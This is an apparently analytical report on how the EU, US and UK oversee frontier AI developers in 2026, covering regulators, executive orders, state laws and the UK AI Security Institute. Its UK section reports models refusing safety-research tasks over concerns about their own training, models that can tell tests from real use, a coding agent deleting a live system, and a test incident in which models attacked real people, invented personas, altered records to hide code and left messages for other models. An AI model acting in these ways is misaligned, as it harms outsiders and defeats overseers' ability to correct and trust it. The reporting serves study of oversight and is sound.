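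The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the requests from the providers' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties.

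Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies protect their models, and the buildings that house them, from theft by a person or an AI. It also asked how much access companies give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

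Virkkunen said that only some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. That fits the policy of asking cooperative companies fewer questions. Because the Commission has not named the recipients, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the office has questioned the companies that pose the greatest risk.

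Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. The recipients of the requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that could lead to formal investigations. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv.

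The questions cover sensible subjects. A company that cannot protect its weights cannot control who uses its model, and external evaluators can find only what their access allows. But the companies supply the answers themselves, and a wrong answer can mislead a regulator for years, as one from the Dutch tax authority did. The AI Office could avoid this by testing some answers early, for instance by checking whether an external evaluator had the access that a company described.

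By late November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about that summer's security incidents. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about training computation and test results.

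### Does the AI Office have enough people?

In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit in July. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, reports that most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The rest of the office does other work, including encouraging the use of AI.

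Forty people is a small staff compared with the FAA's certification service, which has more than 30 times as many and still delegates most of its work. However, the AI Office has fewer companies to watch. If it concentrated on ten developers, it could assign four people to each. That may be enough to read reports and ask good questions, but probably not to evaluate several new models in depth within a few months while also running an investigation. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

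The Commission can also draw on outside help. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and the EU's cybersecurity agency supports its work. The Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance with AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). These resources make the shortage less serious, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Many qualified people presumably work for AI companies or have contracts with them, and the rules on independence make them harder to bring in.

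Most member states missed the August 2025 deadline to appoint a market surveillance authority and a second authority to oversee the bodies that certify AI systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 countries. By 17 June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine countries had designated both authorities, twelve had made some progress, and six had designated neither.

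These figures count appointments, so they don't show how many authorities had the staff to investigate. The delay already matters because national authorities are supposed to enforce the bans on harmful practices and the new labelling rules for most AI systems. In a country without an authority, someone with a complaint about such a system may have no regulator to take it to, unless the problem also violates another law, such as data protection law.

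### Is enforcement too slow, too strict or too political?

Some critics of the Commission want stronger enforcement, while others think the rules cost too much. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises a New York Times report that attributed the Act's slow implementation to fears about competitiveness and to shortages of staff and money.

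Some of this criticism seems premature. The AI Office sent its requests three weeks after it got the power to send them. When reporters asked about security incidents in September, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The closest precedent is enforcement of the DSA. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Even so, many companies took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings.

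A year without fines would therefore be weak evidence that the AI Office had failed. It would be more worrying if the office carried out no evaluations in a year, because evaluations are the main way to check whether the companies' accounts are true. The Act also mostly exempts research and testing before release, which limits what the office can do about an accident inside a laboratory, however fast it works.

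The complaint that the Act burdens companies is much stronger for the high-risk rules than for the rules on frontier developers. A small firm that sells a CV-sorting tool may find it expensive to document and test the tool, particularly when there are no finished standards to follow. That is a fair argument for postponing the high-risk rules, although governments' own lateness was part of the problem and the delay hurts workers and benefit claimants. Frontier developers have far larger budgets and already do a lot of safety testing, and the Omnibus left their duties in place. Virkkunen has also argued that regulation can build the trust that innovation depends on.

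The hardest criticism to answer is that the Commission, which enforces the Act, is a political body. It also proposes laws, promotes European industry and negotiates with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* warns that strict enforcement against American companies could increase transatlantic tensions. Commissioners might delay a justified fine to protect a trade negotiation, or critics might accuse them of political motives when they impose a fine that is deserved.

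There is a good argument for giving the work to the Commission anyway. Christoph points out that the EU left enforcement of its data protection law to 27 national systems, some of which have had too few staff or applied the law inconsistently. A single enforcer avoids that, and few national regulators could afford to evaluate frontier models. The Commission already enforces EU competition law in a similar way, and the Court of Justice can overturn its decisions.

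The court is a better check on excessive enforcement than on weak enforcement. A company that is fined will go to court, but if the Commission decides not to open a case, there is no fine to challenge and the public may never hear about the decision. The European Parliament can ask questions, as it did about staffing, but it often won't know which cases to ask about. The Commission could make Parliament's oversight easier by publishing the names of the companies it questions and its reasons for closing a case, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

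## The United States: voluntary federal testing and state law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Federal agencies test frontier models when developers agree, and the binding rules written for frontier developers come from the states. But the federal government has strong general powers over exports and its own purchases, and in 2026 it used both against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

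### From a reporting duty to voluntary tests

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report their largest AI training runs to the federal government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the run, how it protected the model's weights, and how the model did in safety tests, but it did not need permission to train the model. The department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

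Testing continued because it rested on agreements with companies, not on the reporting duty. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had arranged access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI then renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

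The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is an order, reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, directing the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

CAISI tests for abilities that could threaten national security. Its current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers cannot learn what a model knows about a pathogen if it refuses to discuss it, and users may later find a way around the refusal.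 Specialists from other agencies take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems.

The figure of 40 doesn't show how many different models CAISI tested, how long it had with each, or whether any developer changed a model because of the tests.

CAISI cannot require developers to show it a model or document, and it cannot delay a release, order a fix or impose a fine. A company that dislikes its findings can release the model anyway. Developers presumably cooperate because the government knows things about weapons and foreign hackers that they do not, and because they want good relations with it. These incentives are weakest when a test goes badly and a competitor is about to release a new model.

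The centre is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Developing a single frontier model costs many times as much. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could soften the findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

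Outsiders can do little to check which is happening. In June 2026 the White House, citing national security, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. NIST still lists assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai and new guidance, including practices for handling incidents during training, so the AP's description that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is slightly overstated.

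The centre still tells the public about weaknesses in Chinese models, but it has mostly stopped publishing its findings on American ones. Its mandate also includes guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which gives it a reason to withhold unfavourable findings about American models, even if its tests are excellent.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

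On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave the intelligence services a larger part in testing. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer networks. Its third section deals with frontier models and gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA create a classified set of benchmarks for how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
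2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on would qualify.
4. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is for organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure to get the model early and strengthen their defences with it.

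The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, which might come some time before its public release. News reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release instead.

Step 2 is triggered by what a model can do, while the 2023 order and the EU's AI Act use computation as the trigger. Capabilities are closer to what matters, and measuring them would catch a small model that is very good at hacking. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is covered. The order's trigger is also limited to cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements.

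The order expressly bars reading anything in the section as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies still cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, but the order doesn't oblige anyone to hand over an unreleased model. If a developer declined to take part, the NSA would probably have to wait until the model's release to test it, by which time attackers could be using it too.

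The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the process could miss problems because major developers might decline to take part, the NSA might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers a new target. The order provided no new funding.

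So far the largest developers have taken part. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a specialised cybersecurity model later that month (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Both companies cooperated before the framework was finished, which suggests that their willingness matters more than the procedure.

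### A framework that the public cannot read

In early August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what was in it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies that were not invited learned about it from the press.

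Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and a log of everyone who did. Officials from several agencies would review the model, and they encouraged companies to submit a near-final version.

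Exempting open models is odd on safety grounds, because a review before release is the last chance to act on them. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, if the administration wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

There is a strong case for keeping the benchmarks secret. If the hacking tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or not, making the scores much less meaningful. Foreign governments would also learn which abilities worry the NSA. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process, not the framework. The official defended withholding the framework by saying that when something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Keeping the text private also makes it easier to revise after talking to companies, though nobody at the White House seems to have offered that as a reason.

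Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor reported that companies that officials had not briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about. It also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who feared a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Nolan (2026) quoted critics who thought Washington might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. Nolan also quoted Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, who argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

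The critics have the better case on the framework itself. The IAEA keeps its inspection data confidential but publishes its detection goals and model agreements, so Lyman could check Rokkasho against them. The White House could likewise publish its definitions, the rights of companies under review and how it selects trusted partners, while keeping the test questions secret.

### The export order against Anthropic

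On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market with a letter telling the company to suspend access for every foreign national. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees who were not citizens, according to Fortune (2026).

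US export law made this possible because it can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if neither party leaves the country. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. According to Digital Policy Alert, Commerce ended the restriction on 30 June after the company worked with the government to strengthen security.

In practice this was a recall that took effect within hours. The European Commission has a similar power, but it must apply a published law about AI, and the company can challenge the decision in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce letter cited unspecified "national security authorities" and that the government did not publish it. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules for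 challenging an agency in court.

The order may have been justified. The Congressional Research Service describes a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and 18 days is a short interruption if the alternative was handing a powerful hacking tool to hostile governments. Outsiders cannot judge, because the evidence is secret. But the order certainly changed the meaning of "voluntary". A developer deciding whether to let the NSA see its next model now knows that the government can shut the model down, and may reasonably think it safer to cooperate early. That gives some force to Thierer's complaint about de facto licensing, and it also weakens the worry that companies will ignore the framework.

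### The Pentagon as a customer

A government that buys a lot of AI can set conditions without passing a law, since nobody has to sell to it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an extreme example. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that designation to address sabotage, such as a foreign supplier hiding a back door in a computer chip. It does far more damage than losing a contract, because other defence contractors may have to stop using the company's products in Pentagon work.

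Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarises the results in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, from November 2026:

- In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said publicly.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

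Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to hear the case again. In mid-November the ruling still stood.

The government's argument has some basis, since an army would not want a supplier that could change how its equipment behaves during a war. But every company that trains and updates its own model, including Anthropic's competitors, has some of that ability. Anthropic differed in that it had openly objected to certain uses. The government can argue that this gave the company a motive to interfere, while the California court saw the government's actions as punishment for an opinion. The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but they leave developers unsure how openly they can disagree with their largest potential customer.

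The designation was also a poor tool for overseeing AI safety. The Pentagon was judging whether a supplier suited its needs, and it objected to the company's request for limits on the government's own use of AI. A company that accepted every military use but tested its models badly would not have triggered the same dispute.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law to put safety duties specifically on frontier developers. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and it matters well beyond California because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have their headquarters there.

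The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with less revenue that trained such a model with investors' money would have to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework.

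A large developer must publish that framework and keep it up to date. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risks include help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can redact trade secrets and security details.

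Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are unusual and valuable because the EU's AI Act mostly does not cover models before their release. All frontier developers must also report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines as certain serious harms and failures of control, to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office will publish annual anonymised summaries from 2027.

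Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and must then follow it. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. If a developer promised to test every model for cyberattack skills and skipped a test, California's attorney general could sue it. If the developer had promised only to "consider appropriate testing", the attorney general would have little to sue over, so the law gives careful companies a reason to write vaguer promises. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, because journalists, investors and competitors can see which companies have promised least.

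The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is roughly 0.01% of Calder's annual turnover and far below the EU's maximum fine. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt Calder more than the fine. The law's protection for whistleblowers may be more useful. Employees who work on serious risks can report them to the authorities without retaliation, and large developers must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

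In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that weakened it and brought it much closer to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
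| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| State body responsible | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
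| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The biggest difference between California's and New York's rules may turn out to be which office receives the reports. In California, they go to an agency whose main experience is with earthquakes and wildfires. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to reading large companies' risk reports. The shorter deadline of three days is more useful if the office can act in that time, for example by warning other developers. Illinois has added its own measure, SB 315.

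None of these states has access to unreleased models comparable to CAISI's, so they can't easily check the explanations they can require from companies. CAISI can check models but has no power to impose requirements. Letting CAISI and the states share findings would be an obvious improvement, but CAISI's agreements protect developers' information, and some of its work is classified.

### Attempts to override the states

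Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which is called preemption. House Republicans tried this in May 2025 with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. But a president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so they stayed in force.

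In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published the next attempt, a bipartisan draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The pair followed in July with the FRONTIER Act, which was still meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules.

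Supporters of preemption argue that a company can't sensibly follow fifty different laws, and that states should not set policy for an industry that matters to national security. The first argument is strong for small companies selling AI products across the country, which may face separate rules on hiring, insurance and chatbots. It is much weaker for frontier developers, because they are few and rich, and the laws in California and New York have nearly the same requirements. A developer could write one framework that satisfied both and use the stricter deadline everywhere.

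The disagreement is mostly about what would replace the state laws. Preempting them with a strong federal law would be an improvement, since a national regulator could hire better experts and see classified evidence. Preempting them with a weak law, or with no replacement, would remove the only American rules that require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Congress has not yet passed either kind of law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

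### The Super Intelligence Force and three bills

The administration still prefers to cooperate with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, after a summer of reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, the White House announced a voluntary accord with the industry. Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies were keeping their promises.

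Days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force is to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

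The task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that the report may recommend limiting regulation. The task force is mainly a forum for officials who already have powers elsewhere. The most relevant of these powers belong to the Federal Trade Commission, which can demand information from companies and sue those that deceive consumers. It could, for example, investigate a developer that advertised safety tests it had never carried out.

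Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Trahan's position on that point has changed considerably since June.

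Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the most cautious of the three. The July version would have required the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill lets the government stop a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator would therefore have no fixed standard to cite when explaining why it was blocking one model and not another, and a company would probably challenge the decision in court.

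Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a form of licensing that Executive Order 14409 disclaims. The act would shift the burden of proof to the developer, as type certification does for aircraft. The regulator would need far more staff than CAISI has, and more reliable tests.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. On-site evaluators might notice the kind of late change that the FAA missed in MCAS, and unlike Boeing's designees, they would work for the government. They might still adopt the company's point of view after a few years in its offices, so the regulator would probably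 need to rotate them. Limiting capability growth would be harder, because officials would need a measure of capability that developers could not easily game.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

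## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same job as CAISI in the United States. Its staff test frontier models before release, look for ways around their safeguards, and report what they find to developers and ministers. Like CAISI, it can't demand access to a model or stop a release.

The UK government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Its original mission, quoted in IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes the change as part of a new emphasis on national security and crime.

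The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies that the institute has a budget of about $80 million a year. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than private companies.

The institute is a research organisation inside a government department, so ministers can change its priorities without asking Parliament, as Kyle did. Its website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but ministers reorganised the departments in 2026. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a committee chair, is addressed to an AI minister in the Cabinet Office and a merged business and science department. According to eWeek, the Labour government that took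 office in 2024 planned a bill to make the institute an "arm's length" body, with more independence from ministers. That bill has not become law.

### How the institute tests a model

The institute evaluates models with their developers' consent. Companies that trust the institute give it unreleased models and let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces a minister's list of the risks the institute studies: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, criminal misuse, and AI systems acting on their own.

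To test a model's hacking skills, the institute builds a cyber range, a simulated network containing a target, such as protected data, for the model to find. The model works through many steps without help. Testers repeat the exercise because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The institute also publishes its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use.

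Other tests examine what a model is inclined to do. For the AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment*, staff tested whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. One was an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The testers varied the purpose of the research and how much freedom the model had.

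The institute found no confirmed sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help, citing concerns about the direction of the research or about taking part in their own training. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the user can see it, but it could still slow down safety work. The absence of sabotage is only moderately reassuring, since some models could distinguish tests from real use.

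Developers get the detailed findings, including weaknesses they can fix before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The public learns less. According to Longterm Wiki, one early evaluation found that all the models tested were highly vulnerable to basic methods of bypassing their safeguards, but it identified them only by colour, so customers could not tell which companies made them. The sabotage study named its models, which makes it much more useful for holding a company to account.

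If a developer disagrees with the institute's findings, it can release the model anyway. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The institute could publish its objections, but the company might then refuse to share its next model. Ministers can also apply pressure. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, issued a statement with no legal force, telling developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

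### What the sector regulators leave uncovered

Britain leaves most enforcement to existing regulators. When a minister was asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament.

Suppose a British bank uses a model from Calder, the imaginary American developer, to assess loan applications. If the model treats some applicants unfairly, the financial and data protection regulators can investigate the bank. They know the relevant law, and the bank has to answer them. But if the model breaks into another company's network during testing at Calder, there is no bank, hospital or employer for a sector regulator to investigate. A fault in the model could also affect a bank, a hospital and a recruiter at once, and each of their three regulators would see only a small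 part of the problem.

Two parliamentary committees have concluded that this is not enough. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers fragmented regulation, uncertain legal liability and the difficulty of tracing what caused a harm. The committee wants a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). The business committee lists ten gaps in British law. For example, no authority can demand access to a model, require a developer to report an incident, or halt a dangerous release, and there are too few controls on how companies use models internally.

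Even compulsory testing before release would leave a gap. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, and concluded that too little monitoring happens once a model is in use inside an organisation. They describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was asked to fix a routine bug. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

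The government has moved slowly towards legislation. In May 2026 a minister still defended the existing approach, pointing to new powers over unregulated chatbots (Westminster Brief). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September the government declined to support a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was exploring narrower measures.

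In October the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services, to deal with AI systems that escape human control and to get near misses reported. It then proposed a new clause for the bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The government would then no longer depend entirely on companies' consent. But this discretion needs limits, such as a published test for when officials may use it and a right of appeal. Without limits, British companies could face the uncertainty that American ones faced after the export order against Anthropic.

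The institute influences this debate despite lacking powers. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs on 30 November and set out four principles, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). They include independent verification, possibly by experts working inside the companies, and rapid reporting of incidents. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation, so they don't yet oblige companies to do anything.

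### The incident of July 2026

In late July 2026 the institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them in 122 runs. It gave the models access to the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, a model used that access to act against real people and organisations. The institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

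In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and left messages for other models working on the same task, and some of those models found and used the messages. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

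The report's figures imply these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with harmful actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not fully independent, because some models used what earlier ones had left behind, so 21% may overstate how often Mythos 5 would do this unprompted. The zero for the other five models is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each had about nine runs, a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still show no misbehavior about one time in eight.

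The institute attributes the behaviour partly to its own mistakes. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the model believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But in other runs Mythos 5 had everything it needed and still attacked. When the institute replayed the scenario that autumn, telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often, which is evidence against the explanation that it attacked because it thought the people were fictional.

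The harmful activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has since begun adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block a model during a test. Staff now have to justify giving a model internet access and check that the model can complete the task as intended. Staff also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

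### Who checks the tester?

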